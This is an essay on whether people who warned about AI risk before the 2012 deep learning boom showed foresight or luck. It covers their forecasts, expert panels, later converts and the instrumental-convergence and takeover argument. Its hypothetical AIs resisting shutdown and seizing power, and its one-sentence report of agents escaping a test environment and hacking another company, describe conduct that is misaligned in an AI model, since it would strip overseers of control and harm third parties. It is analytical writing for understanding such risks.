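# Were the people who worried about AI before deep learning prophetic or lucky?

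## Who warned about AI before 2012, and what the question asks

AI risk is the danger that advanced artificial intelligence escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. From about 2000, a few people argued publicly that this danger was real and that somebody should be working on it. AI research was in a long slump at the time. In autumn 2012, a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and other researchers adopted the method within a year or two. A decade later, the general public was using systems developed from it to get answers to questions. In 2023, twenty-eight countries signed a declaration at a summit on AI safety.

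The warnings came before the boom. The people who gave them may have had foresight, or they may have been lucky, as somebody usually is when enough people make predictions. Or the warnings may have helped cause the boom, in which case the order of events is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems.

The early advocates, those who warned publicly about AI risk before the autumn of 2012, were mainly the Singularity Institute in the United States, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and writers on the website LessWrong.

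### The early advocates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, was twenty when he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. The institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, gives its original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily follow human morality, and the institute turned most of its research towards making such a machine safe. But its official purpose from 2007 to 2009 was still to develop a "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The sums involved were small, and it was a notable event for the institute when the investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000 in the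 winter of 2005–06.

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the money came from a small portion of James Martin's gift of over £70 million to Oxford. The institute was initially set up for three years but lasted until 2024. AI was one of several subjects it studied, since it defined its business as "big-picture questions for human civilization".

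Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009 with essays on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI that he had written for Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had begun in 2006. The site became a community and a source of recruits for the Singularity Institute, many of whose visiting fellows had first heard of the institute through LessWrong.

In 2008, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in his paper "The Basic AI Drives" that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself and gather resources, whatever its purpose. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* records that Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher who had received a Singularity Institute prize, co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010.

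The worry was older than all of them. The statistician I. J. Good had written in 1965 about machines that design better machines, but before 2000 the worry had no organisation. By the end of the decade it also had a little recognition. The 2009 edition of the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, cited Yudkowsky. But in May 2012, five months before the Toronto result, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute to donors.

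### AI research in the 2000s

The Singularity Institute opened when interest in AI was near its lowest. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules written by hand, during the 1980s, but that boom had ended. According to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. The term "artificial intelligence" carried a stigma, so some groups continued their work under other names. Rodney Brooks, a robot builder who later ran the AI laboratory at MIT, had complained in 1991 that "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more."

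Useful work continued all the same. Statistical methods made speech recognition usable on home computers by the end of the 1990s, and Brooks's company sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners. AI theory had moved towards probability, and Russell and Norvig had built their textbook around the "agent", a system that perceives its surroundings and, in the ideal case, acts to get the best expected result. The early advocates borrowed this idea. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes the safety work of the 2000s as a turn from futurist speculation to decision theory, in line with wider AI research. In that respect the advocates were closer to the mainstream than their reputation suggests.

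Neural networks, however, were not mainstream. A neural network is made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In training, an algorithm takes an example, measures how far off the network's answer was, works backwards from the output layer to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes this loop repeating over thousands, millions or even trillions of examples. Deep learning means training networks with many layers of these units on large amounts of data, so that the system learns its behaviour instead of following rules written by a programmer.

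The training method became popular in 1986, and ten years later banks were using machines trained with it to read the digits on cheques. Then interest faded. A computer-vision researcher who had himself been a sceptic recalls, in Communications of the ACM, an inside joke that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chances at the field's own conference. A few researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yann LeCun in New York and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, persisted but had little success on the tests their colleagues cared about. Around the time of the 2012 contest, the leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

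People who followed the field through its most respected conferences had little reason to expect the success of deep learning, though there were signs of it. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students spent a summer at Microsoft applying neural networks to speech, and within months they matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade.

### AlexNet and what followed

ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million photographs from the web, which Fei-Fei Li's research group paid online workers to label. An annual contest gave entrants about 1.2 million of these pictures, in 1,000 categories, to train their programs. Each program then had five guesses to identify each of a set of new pictures, and its error rate was the share it got wrong on all five. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep neural network, now usually called AlexNet, which had an error rate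 of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) reports that the winning error rate of 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, and that a single network of the main design had an error rate of 18.2%. That would still have won easily. The contest's 2010 test gives a better sense of the jump. The best published error rate on that test had fallen only from 28.2% to 25.7% since the original competition, and AlexNet's design lowered it to 17.0%.

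The basic design came from the 1980s. Krizhevsky and his colleagues added some technical improvements, but most of the change was in the supply of labelled pictures and computing power, and the computing power came from the video-game industry. Training one network took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs). They wrote that they expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". That was a forecast too, and a good one, since by 2015 deeper networks on better hardware had cut the error by a further factor of three.

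The sceptic who remembered the joke about titles was in the room when the team presented its result. He writes that everyone was impressed but that people argued over whether the success would carry over to other tasks and whether other groups could reproduce it. Settling both questions took a year or two of experiments.

The method spread from pictures to Atari games, the board game Go and protein folding. Present-day chatbots developed from language models, networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. A new network design, the transformer, allowed researchers to train much larger language models, and these could do many tasks for which nobody had specifically trained them. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in late 2022. The computing power used to train leading systems had doubled about every two years before the boom. For the years since, Burden and colleagues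 give doubling times between 3.4 and 9.9 months, depending on the period and the count.

### The argument for AI risk

The core argument starts from the claim that AI could become far more capable than people, perhaps quickly, because a machine that is good at designing machines can improve its own successors (a hypothetical period of such rapid improvement is called a takeoff). A system can be excellent at prediction and planning in pursuit of almost any goal, so high capability does not ensure good goals. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. But capable systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to resist interference and acquire power, because a system can't reach its goal if someone switches it off or changes the goal, and more resources help with nearly everything. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and it builds on Omohundro's drives. Finally, it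 is very hard to state a goal that captures everything people care about. In Bostrom's 2003 example, a superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory. Asking for exactly one million paperclips does not obviously help, since the machine can never be quite certain of its count and may use the planet's resources to keep checking. If all these steps hold, a machine much more capable than people, with even slightly wrong goals, would by default take control from them, and they could not take it back.

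This is a conditional warning that a certain kind of machine would be dangerous if somebody built it. It gives no date and does not depend on neural networks in particular. It does assume that an advanced AI would pursue some goal consistently, as the textbook's ideal agent does. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures known, do not obviously behave like that.

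### Four separate claims

Asking whether the early advocates were right runs together at least four claims:

- AI would become very important.
- It would do so at about this time.
- People would build it in this way, by training large neural networks on large amounts of data.
- It would be dangerous.

None of them entails any of the others, and people have held them in most combinations. The inventor Ray Kurzweil believed that AI would transform everything, named 2045 as the year of the "singularity", his term for the great transformation, and was cheerful about it. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio bet their careers on neural networks, a bet that required no opinion about extinction. Yudkowsky himself, in 2000, was convinced of AI's importance and was trying to hurry it along; he added the danger afterwards. (His view of neural networks was a low one.)

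The claims also differ in how we can check them. The claim that AI would be important is the easiest to check, at least in its modest form, and it wasn't obvious when the advocates made it. In a 2003 book, Martin Rees, an astronomer who was himself worried about catastrophes, placed Kurzweil and the writer Vernor Vinge at or beyond "the visionary fringe". The stronger claim, that AI will be the most important event of the century, is still open. Claims about timing can earn credit only if somebody wrote down a date, or at least a range, beforehand. We can check claims about how people would build AI by comparing old documents with the systems that now exist.

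The claim about danger is hard to judge. If the worst version comes true, nobody will be left to judge it, and the fact that it hasn't happened yet is little evidence against it, because the warning was about machines much more capable than people. Researchers can still test parts of the argument, such as whether real systems pursue goals that their makers did not intend. Much of the disagreement over "prophetic" and "lucky" probably comes from people judging different claims. Admirers have in mind the claims about importance and danger, while critics have in mind those about dates and methods, so both may be correct.

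### Dating the boom and dating human-level AI

The boom that began in 2012 is a different event from the arrival of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, though forecasters define it differently. Most old timeline forecasts, which give a date or range of dates, are about human-level AI rather than about when neural networks would start to win contests. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that machines of human-level intelligence were feasible within fifty years, and in 1998 that they were achievable by 2040. In 2011 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel published a survey of experts on how long human-level AI would take.

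AlexNet therefore neither confirms nor refutes a forecast of 2040. Its builders did not claim that it did, and they noted that their network was still "many orders of magnitude" short of the part of the human brain that recognises objects. Suppose two people in 2005 both predict human-level AI for 2040. One expects thirty-five years of programming by hand. The other expects neural networks to take over the field around 2012, once there is enough data and computing power. Only the second person foresaw the deep learning boom, even though both gave the same date for human-level AI.

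The early advocates did not predict that the boom would begin in 2012, but this counts only weakly against them, because even specialists in computer vision, AlexNet's own field, doubted deep learning until the results came in. Still, worrying about AI before the boom is not the same as predicting the boom. Someone who started warning in 2000 about a machine expected in 2040 would also have been early if AlexNet had come in 2025.

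## The case for foresight

In the summer of 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist, went to his first conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He knew them mainly for giving to global health charities, and was surprised that most of the people he met wanted to talk about AI risk. Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk were on the main panel. Matthews wrote in Vox that he worried speculation about a technology that did not exist was drawing the movement away from the world's poorest people. In April 2026 he took back that criticism in *The AI people have been right a lot*, writing that it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

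Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grant-maker that funds AI safety research, as he mentions in the essay. His job doesn't affect whether his reasons are sound, but it makes his change of mind weaker evidence than it would be if he were still a reporter.

### What Matthews takes back

He now thinks much of his scepticism came from rules of thumb about whom to believe. Only a small community took the danger seriously. He reasoned that if it were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements, as climate scientists do, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He was also biased against anything that sounded like futurism, though he doubts he could have said so at the time. He could think about self-driving cars because companies were already testing them, but a machine that could outsmart a person took too many leaps of imagination.

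Matthews has concluded that the institutions he watched were worse at prediction than he had thought, or had less reason to try. Most computer scientists did not expect deep learning to go as far as it has, and businesses were also unprepared for sudden change during the covid pandemic.

His concession is limited, though. The people he met in 2015 disagreed about how dangerous AI was, and they still do, so he doesn't think he was mistaken not to adopt their exact views. But they were all open to the idea that AI could be hugely important and would probably improve quite quickly, and he thinks he was wrong to dismiss that. He still does not expect AI-directed robot factories in the desert any time soon, and he doubts forecasts of 30% annual economic growth, although he would now listen to the case for them. He has conceded that AI is important and made a looser concession about timing, but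 he does not claim that the advocates have been proved right about the danger.

Matthews also argues that the same community has kept forecasting well. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made predictions about AI in 2025, which he judges very accurate, except that they greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026; Matthews puts the likely figure at $650–700 billion. These are respectable forecasts, but they look only a year or two ahead and follow trends that anyone could already see, so it's hard to learn from them whether someone in 2005 could have known what was coming. Even the 2015 conference took place three years after AlexNet, so crediting the early advocates with foresight requires earlier evidence than Matthews offers.

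### From possibility to importance

The advocates' argument started from the possibility of a machine that thinks as well as a person. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Singularity Institute paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, takes the next step from I. J. Good's idea that such machines would keep improving themselves, "quickly leaving human intelligence far behind". The advocates concluded that if this can happen at all, whether it goes well matters more than almost anything else, and somebody should be working on it. The argument did not depend on how AI research was going in any particular year, so the slump of the 2000s was no objection to it. Those who credit the advocates with foresight do so mainly because they asked what would happen if the field succeeded, when most people judged AI by what it could already do.

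They then acted on it, and Matthews emphasizes the later careers of people he met in 2015. Chris Olah more or less founded the study of what goes on inside neural networks and helped found the AI company Anthropic. Amanda Askell, then a philosophy student, now shapes the personality of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Buck Shlegeris, then a programmer at PayPal, went on to found Redwood Research, which does technical safety work.

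People who staked their careers on AI had a lot to lose if they were wrong, so their choice is good evidence that they were sincere, but weaker evidence that they were right. Matthews admits that he has forgotten some of the people he met, and presumably the ones who became famous are easier to remember. Askell and Shlegeris had not yet moved to AI safety full time. Those careers would also have worked out just as well if AI had turned out to be important and harmless. Stories about choosing to be early are more convincing when they come from the years when a matched $100,000 was major news for the Singularity Institute, because the people who joined it then had much less to gain.

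### The field's view in 2009

There is a good record of what mainstream researchers thought at the time. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's professional society, commissioned a study of AI's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists twenty-five participants, who met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California after months of discussion by email and phone. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to debate the safety of modifying genes.

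*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group that examined these questions suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes".

The interim report gives hardly any argument for that low likelihood. Horvitz and Selman describe AI's progress as graceful and note that researchers found the pace somewhat disappointing. They also trace much of the worry to popular novels and films. But the panel's members wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion". The panel also raised the possibility of computer viruses that learn, a concern that looks perceptive in hindsight.

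About five years later, the panel's other chair, Bart Selman of Cornell, recalled in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel had seen no great urgency because the warnings "came from outside AI" and seemed alarmist. By the time of the slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly, he says, because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. Deep learning accounted for much of this advance, which he says the field had not expected.

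So in Selman's account, results changed researchers' minds, rather than the advocates' arguments. That makes the change more impressive in one way, because these researchers were not just following a fashion for worrying. But the results showed how fast AI was progressing, and were not yet evidence that it would be hard to control.

### Inside a deep learning laboratory

In *Facing AI extinction*, the AI researcher David Krueger recalls that he had come across the arguments for AI risk before 2012. He did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime, and he assumed that researchers must have good reasons for not worrying. Late in 2012 he took Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks and decided that human-level AI might be only a couple of decades away. The next year he joined Yoshua Bengio's department in Montreal as a master's student. He expected to learn either that the experts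 had good reasons to be calm or that they looked forward to machines replacing people. A few did look forward to it, but most had not really thought about it.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument into the newspapers in 2014. Krueger recalls Bengio saying that people had read too much science fiction, and going on Radio Canada to play down the danger. Krueger objected on the research group's mailing list, drawing sixty-six replies, eleven of them from Bengio. From those weeks, he best remembers Bengio's argument that whales have bigger brains than people and are not superintelligent. Bengio soon came to think it was fine for a few people to think about the problem. Andrew Ng, who had been on the 2009 panel, compared the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

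Krueger attributes all this to culture and history. After several rounds of hype, AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and narrowed their ambitions to specific tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant, often without knowing their arguments.

If Krueger is right, Matthews's rule of thumb failed because these experts had mostly been studying something else. Agreement among experts is good evidence when they have studied the question. Krueger is a partisan recalling arguments he thinks he won, and the 2009 panel is a partial counterexample, since its members spent months on the subject. But Selman gave a fairly similar account of his own side.

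### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

"I should have seen this coming much earlier," Bengio said, as quoted in Fortune (2025). He gives the release of ChatGPT as his turning point, along with thoughts about his grandson's future. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he explained that recent advances had made it more plausible that machines would soon plan and pursue goals over complex tasks. Companies have a large commercial reason to build such machines, because replacing workers requires long-term planning. The assumption that an advanced AI would pursue goals at all is an old weak point in the argument for AI risk, and Bengio's answer is that customers will pay for AI that does. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year".

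Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI (IBTimes UK, *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'*, 2026). For most of his career he had assumed that making AI smarter was good and that machines smarter than people were a long way off, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics (*Geoffrey Hinton Warns of AI Extinction Risk Within Three Years*). In September 2026 he briefed United States senators. That month, Ma (2026) quoted him in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* as saying that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people".

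That is instrumental convergence, more or less as Steve Omohundro described it in 2008. One of the dangers Hinton now describes is therefore the same one the early advocates described. This supports them more than a general change of mood would, since he could have come to fear AI for other reasons, such as unemployment or weapons.

However, if the worried community persuaded Hinton, even with good arguments, his agreement is not a separate check on whether that community is right. HeadTopics also reports that Hinton used to expect AI to surpass people in about a decade, but that after attending lectures by Paul Christiano, he cut this to perhaps eighteen months. Christiano is an AI safety researcher with roots in effective altruism. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), he sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of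 control "in the very near term".

### The statement of September 2026

On 28 September 2026 twenty-two people published the kind of joint statement that Matthews had looked for in 2015. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that an intelligence explosion is possible and that losing control of AI could, at the extreme, lead to human extinction. The twenty-two include Hinton, Bengio, the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, all writing in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close*. They also include Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith, who were both on the 2009 panel. That panel suggested reassuring the public, whereas the 2026 paper asks governments to prepare urgently.

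The mechanism is still Good's loop of AI improving AI. Chan and colleagues add data on whether the loop would speed up or fade. Research tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas, so the loop speeds up only if a growing workforce of AI researchers more than offsets the growing difficulty. They express this balance as a number, *r*. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if *r* is below 1, holds steady if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

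Those are large ifs, as the authors acknowledge. The data are limited, and nobody yet knows whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as AI systems grow. If they do, the available data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. So the paper does not confirm what Good and the Singularity Institute said, but it does show that some leading researchers now treat the possibility of an explosion as an open, measurable question. The 2009 panel treated it mainly as a matter for public reassurance.

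It is harder to say how far expert opinion as a whole has moved, because people sign papers they agree with. Some prominent people have not changed their views at all. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Ezra Klein that Hinton's predictions had all proved wrong and that Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction had no scientific basis. The Bengali-language newspaper Ajker Patrika reported the exchange.

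### Credit without a date

Hinton replied to Huang that he is not predicting a particular event. He said that if somebody told you a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, you would not get on it.

People who credit the early advocates make a similar argument about conditional warnings. Suppose an engineer says that a bridge will collapse if a forty-tonne lorry drives over it. She can be right without knowing when such a lorry will come, and if strengthening the bridge takes twenty years, she has to give the warning while the lorry is still hypothetical. The advocates also predicted dates, and some of those have passed without the event. That counts against their forecasts of timing, but not against their conditional warnings.

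Acting on the warning doesn't require a best guess about the date either. Suppose making advanced AI safe would take twenty years of research, and there is a 10% chance of human-level AI within twenty years. If the loss would be great enough, it makes sense to start now, even if the most likely date is fifty years away. In 80000_Hours (2026), *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, Bengio says even a 1% chance of something going really badly is unacceptable to him.

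But the same sum shows that the case for "somebody should work on this now" depended partly on timing, because it needs some real chance that AI will arrive before the safety work is finished. Before 2012, for example, Krueger knew the conditional warning and found the arguments pretty good, but he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and he did not go into the field until Hinton's course changed his estimate. The early advocates thought the chance was already high enough to act on, while the 2009 panel saw no great urgency. On that narrower question the advocates look better than the panel, I think by a wide margin, whatever one makes of their dates. How much credit they deserve also depends on how many other alarms they were raising.

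### Right about progress, right about danger?

Some readers who replied to Matthews's essay objected that AI progress and AI risk are separate matters. One had thought AI would come to nothing and found a forecast of human-level AI by 2047 ludicrously optimistic. He now grants that the worried people were right about progress, but thinks what they have done about the risk is a different debate. Another reader pointed out that *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had spread the idea of dangerous machines long ago, and saw no strong evidence that decades of safety work had made AI any safer. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj agrees that Matthews was wrong in 2015, but suspects that being right led some of the worried people to help build the AI they feared.

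The objection is a good one, because being right about AI's progress does not make someone a reliable judge of its danger. Kurzweil expected AI to become powerful and was optimistic about it. Hinton may be the best example, since he foresaw the potential of neural networks better than almost anyone but, by his own account, spent most of his career without much worry about where they led.

The advocates' defenders answer that progress was the premise most people rejected. The 2009 panel doubted that people would lose control of AI, but its interim report mentions only the field's disappointing pace and contains no argument that machines far cleverer than people would be easy to control. When the pace changed, several of those who knew the technology best found that they had few objections to the rest of the argument. Machines in the films tend to rebel out of malice, whereas the paperclip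 machine would do harm through indifference alone. If anything, the films probably hurt the advocates by making the worry familiar and easy to dismiss, as Bengio once did.

This answer removes the sceptics' most popular reason for comfort, but a record of good guesses about progress can't establish that the danger is real. That takes evidence of how AI systems behave, including the OpenAI agents that, as Chan and colleagues recount, got out of a test environment and hacked into another company.

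## The case for coincidence

Nobody seems to have argued outright that the early advocates were lucky. Critics have made points that together make that case, though usually while arguing about something else, such as how far to trust Eliezer Yudkowsky's current estimates of the danger. On this view, the advocates' reasons for worrying in 2000 had nothing to do with what later made AI succeed. They would have published the same warnings even if neural networks had stayed obscure, and it was chance that deep learning took off while they were still publishing them.

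### The dates Yudkowsky gave

In 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, worried that people were taking his word for it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) collects predictions by Yudkowsky that Garfinkel considered dramatic and overconfident, two of which have clearly failed.

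One forecast comes from an essay that Yudkowsky finished revising in 1999, about nanotechnology, the proposed building of machines atom by atom. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised the idea, was giving 2013 as a rough date, Yudkowsky reported, but Yudkowsky's own guess was "no later than 2010". He thought it virtually certain that somebody would then misuse the technology, which would be powerful enough to destroy the planet. The other forecast dates from 2001, when he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". 2020 has passed, and the institute has built no such machine.

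Both quotations fit what Yudkowsky wrote elsewhere at the time, with one qualification. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000), he set 2010 as the target for building a smarter-than-human AI and said he would prefer 2005. But he called this "not the most likely date" and allowed that AI and nanotechnology might both develop more slowly. The target was his deadline for finishing before more destructive technologies arrived, so missing it was a smaller error than a wrong forecast would have been.

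By January 2001, Yudkowsky was treating his target date as a forecast. A member of a mailing list remarked that his date for the singularity, by which Yudkowsky meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. In his reply, *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he kept a range running up to 2020 but called 2025 "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date. His main reason was that he had worked out how to build the machine himself on a network of ordinary computers. He had also decided that the brain needs so much parallel hardware mostly because its parts run at only about 200 cycles a second, so a fast computer could manage with a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the computing power he had previously allowed. Nanotechnology had also advanced faster than he expected. He mentioned other people's progress in AI only in passing.

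So his date moved by seventeen years mostly because he was confident in his own design. In a 1996 message, *Nanotechnology*, he had extrapolated from hardware and estimated that computers would match the brain in about 2025, although he called the argument implausible in the same message. Whatever happens next, 2025 was a better guess than 2008, so four more years of thinking about AI had made his forecast worse.

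AlexNet came only two years after Yudkowsky's date of 2010, but it was an advance in image classification, and he had predicted a machine that would outthink everybody.

The dates bear on luck because they help explain why he started so early. Someone who thinks the world may have ten years left has a stronger reason to found an institute at twenty than someone who expects the same danger in 2040. The Singularity Institute may therefore have been in place before the boom because of a mistaken forecast. Garfinkel came close to saying this in reflections he wrote after the post started a long argument. He thought pioneers deserve some extra weight, but that people can also be early because they are overconfident.

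Other people were more careful. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* records that in 1997 Nick Bostrom thought superintelligence plausible in the first third of this century, and that in 2008 he added that he did not put the probability above half. Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised by a singularity before 2005 or after 2030, and he kept to those years in his talk notes, *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010). Neither forecast has failed yet, though Vinge's twenty-five-year range is not much of a test. So the clear misses are mostly Yudkowsky's, although he was the institute's central thinker.

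### How much the misses count

Garfinkel says that he cherry-picked these examples because they were bad, and that a full survey would surely give a better impression. He thought there was about a 50% chance that he would want to correct something in the post. He later regretted not explaining how he chose the examples. Some years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists and got the impression that a dramatic, confident belief about technology had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He left this general claim out because he was not sure he could defend it, and used the examples that came to mind.

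Yudkowsky was also very young. Garfinkel raised this himself and admitted that it might be unfair to bring up something so old. But when someone in the discussion compared it to digging up a bad high-school essay, he disagreed. He argued that hardly anyone that age concludes that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then founds an organisation to deal with it. He also thought the old belief closely resembled the current one, since in both cases Yudkowsky considered near-term doom from an emerging technology very likely.

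Yudkowsky has since disowned his early work, telling readers to treat anything from 2001 or before as written by a different person with the same name. According to Garfinkel, when Yudkowsky discusses his early mistakes, he mostly explains why he took so long to worry about AI, not why his dates were wrong. That is a fair complaint, but people change between twenty and thirty, and an abandoned prediction is poor evidence of what someone believes now.

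But if defenders discount Yudkowsky's writings of 1999 and 2001 because he was a different person then, they must also discount the founding of the institute, which opened in July 2000, in the middle of the period he disowns. His foresight then has to start around 2003, when he had come to see AI itself as the danger. That is still nine years before AlexNet, so the advocates keep most of their head start.

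Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who replied under the post, thought Garfinkel was using the wrong standard. He argued that developing new ideas is very different from forecasting next year's events, and that anyone who does it will have a mixed record. Most people with no embarrassing predictions, he said, have made no big claims. He suspected that hindsight makes the arguments for AI risk look easier to invent than they were. In his view, someone like Yudkowsky is mainly useful for showing others which ideas to take seriously, and they can discount his confidence when they borrow the ideas. Garfinkel answered that he disputed only the reliability of Yudkowsky's probabilities, not his originality.

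Ngo's defence is good, but it partly supports the case for luck. If the advocates' talent was for choosing the subject, the twelve years between the founding of the institute and AlexNet are not part of their achievement, and they would deserve the same credit if the gap had been five years or fifty.

### An institute founded to outrun nanotechnology

The previous section defends the advocates partly on the grounds that they chose AI when nobody else cared about it. But Yudkowsky at first saw AI as a remedy for a different danger, nanotechnology. In *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he had announced an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" By January 1999 he had a reason to hurry. In *Re: Major Technologies* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he predicted that the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive and that somebody would reduce the Earth to "grey goo", a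 mass of tiny machines that make copies of themselves from whatever they touch.

Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 followed from this. He reasoned that a smarter-than-human AI could prevent such a catastrophe, so people had to build one before nanotechnology matured. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote, and he proposed a non-profit institute to raise money and employ programmers. Garfinkel wrote that, as he understood it, fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute, and the plan supports this. That kind of nanotechnology did not arrive by 2010 and has not arrived since.

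The plan didn't involve neural networks either. Yudkowsky thought the best existing AI was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb and had done well at a war game and at designing circuits. He wanted volunteers to write an AI architecture together over the internet, as they had written the Linux operating system, and he thought its first commercial use would be helping programmers find bugs. A new programming language called Flare would support it. In a description that Garfinkel quotes, the Singularity Institute promised that Flare would solve problems that nobody could realistically solve in any other language. The growth of the Web inspired all this. Yudkowsky wanted AI to develop in "Internet time" and hoped, reasonably for early 2000, that Silicon Valley millionaires would pay for it.

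The institute later turned to safety because Yudkowsky changed his views about morality and goals, not because of an experiment. The Future of Humanity Institute was not founded in response to a laboratory result either. David Krueger, by contrast, entered the field in response to the progress of neural networks. The founders of 2000 had no such signal, or at least did not record one.

A warning can be true whatever led people to it, but the advocates' admirers usually credit them with more than being right. If, as the admirers say, the argument did not depend on how research was going, it would have sounded just as good in 1980 or 2040. It therefore can't contain information about when the field will succeed, and if it came shortly before a success, the timing was a coincidence.

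The one real connection between the early forecasts and the boom is computing power. The dates Yudkowsky gave in 1996 rested on the growth of hardware, and so did Bostrom's argument in 2000 that people should take the prospect of human-level AI before 2050 seriously. Faster processors were one of the main causes of AlexNet's success. This supports Bostrom more than Yudkowsky, because Yudkowsky had cut his estimate of the necessary hardware by a factor of at least a thousand. He also later wrote on his website that the singularity he worked on had little to do with the steady improvement of computer chips. Still, "unconnected" is too strong a word for the advocates as a group.

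### Warnings from 1863 to 1965

Worry about machines is also much older than the Singularity Institute. TechSpot's *In 1863, one man warned us about AI* quotes a letter in which the English writer Samuel Butler treated machines as evolving species and concluded, "We are ourselves creating our own successors."

Sixteen years later, the novelist George Eliot published *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*. In one chapter, the narrator, Theophrastus, argues with his friend Trost, who believes that machines will free people from drudgery for higher things. Theophrastus has seen a device at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and rejects the light ones. He has also heard of a machine that draws correct conclusions, and supposes that somebody will improve it into "an automaton for finding true premises". Trost protests that machines depend on people to build and feed them. Theophrastus asks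 why they should not eventually repair themselves, find their own fuel and reproduce. Natural selection, he says, "must drive men altogether out of the field" after that, leaving the planet to machines that do everything people do, only better, and without consciousness.

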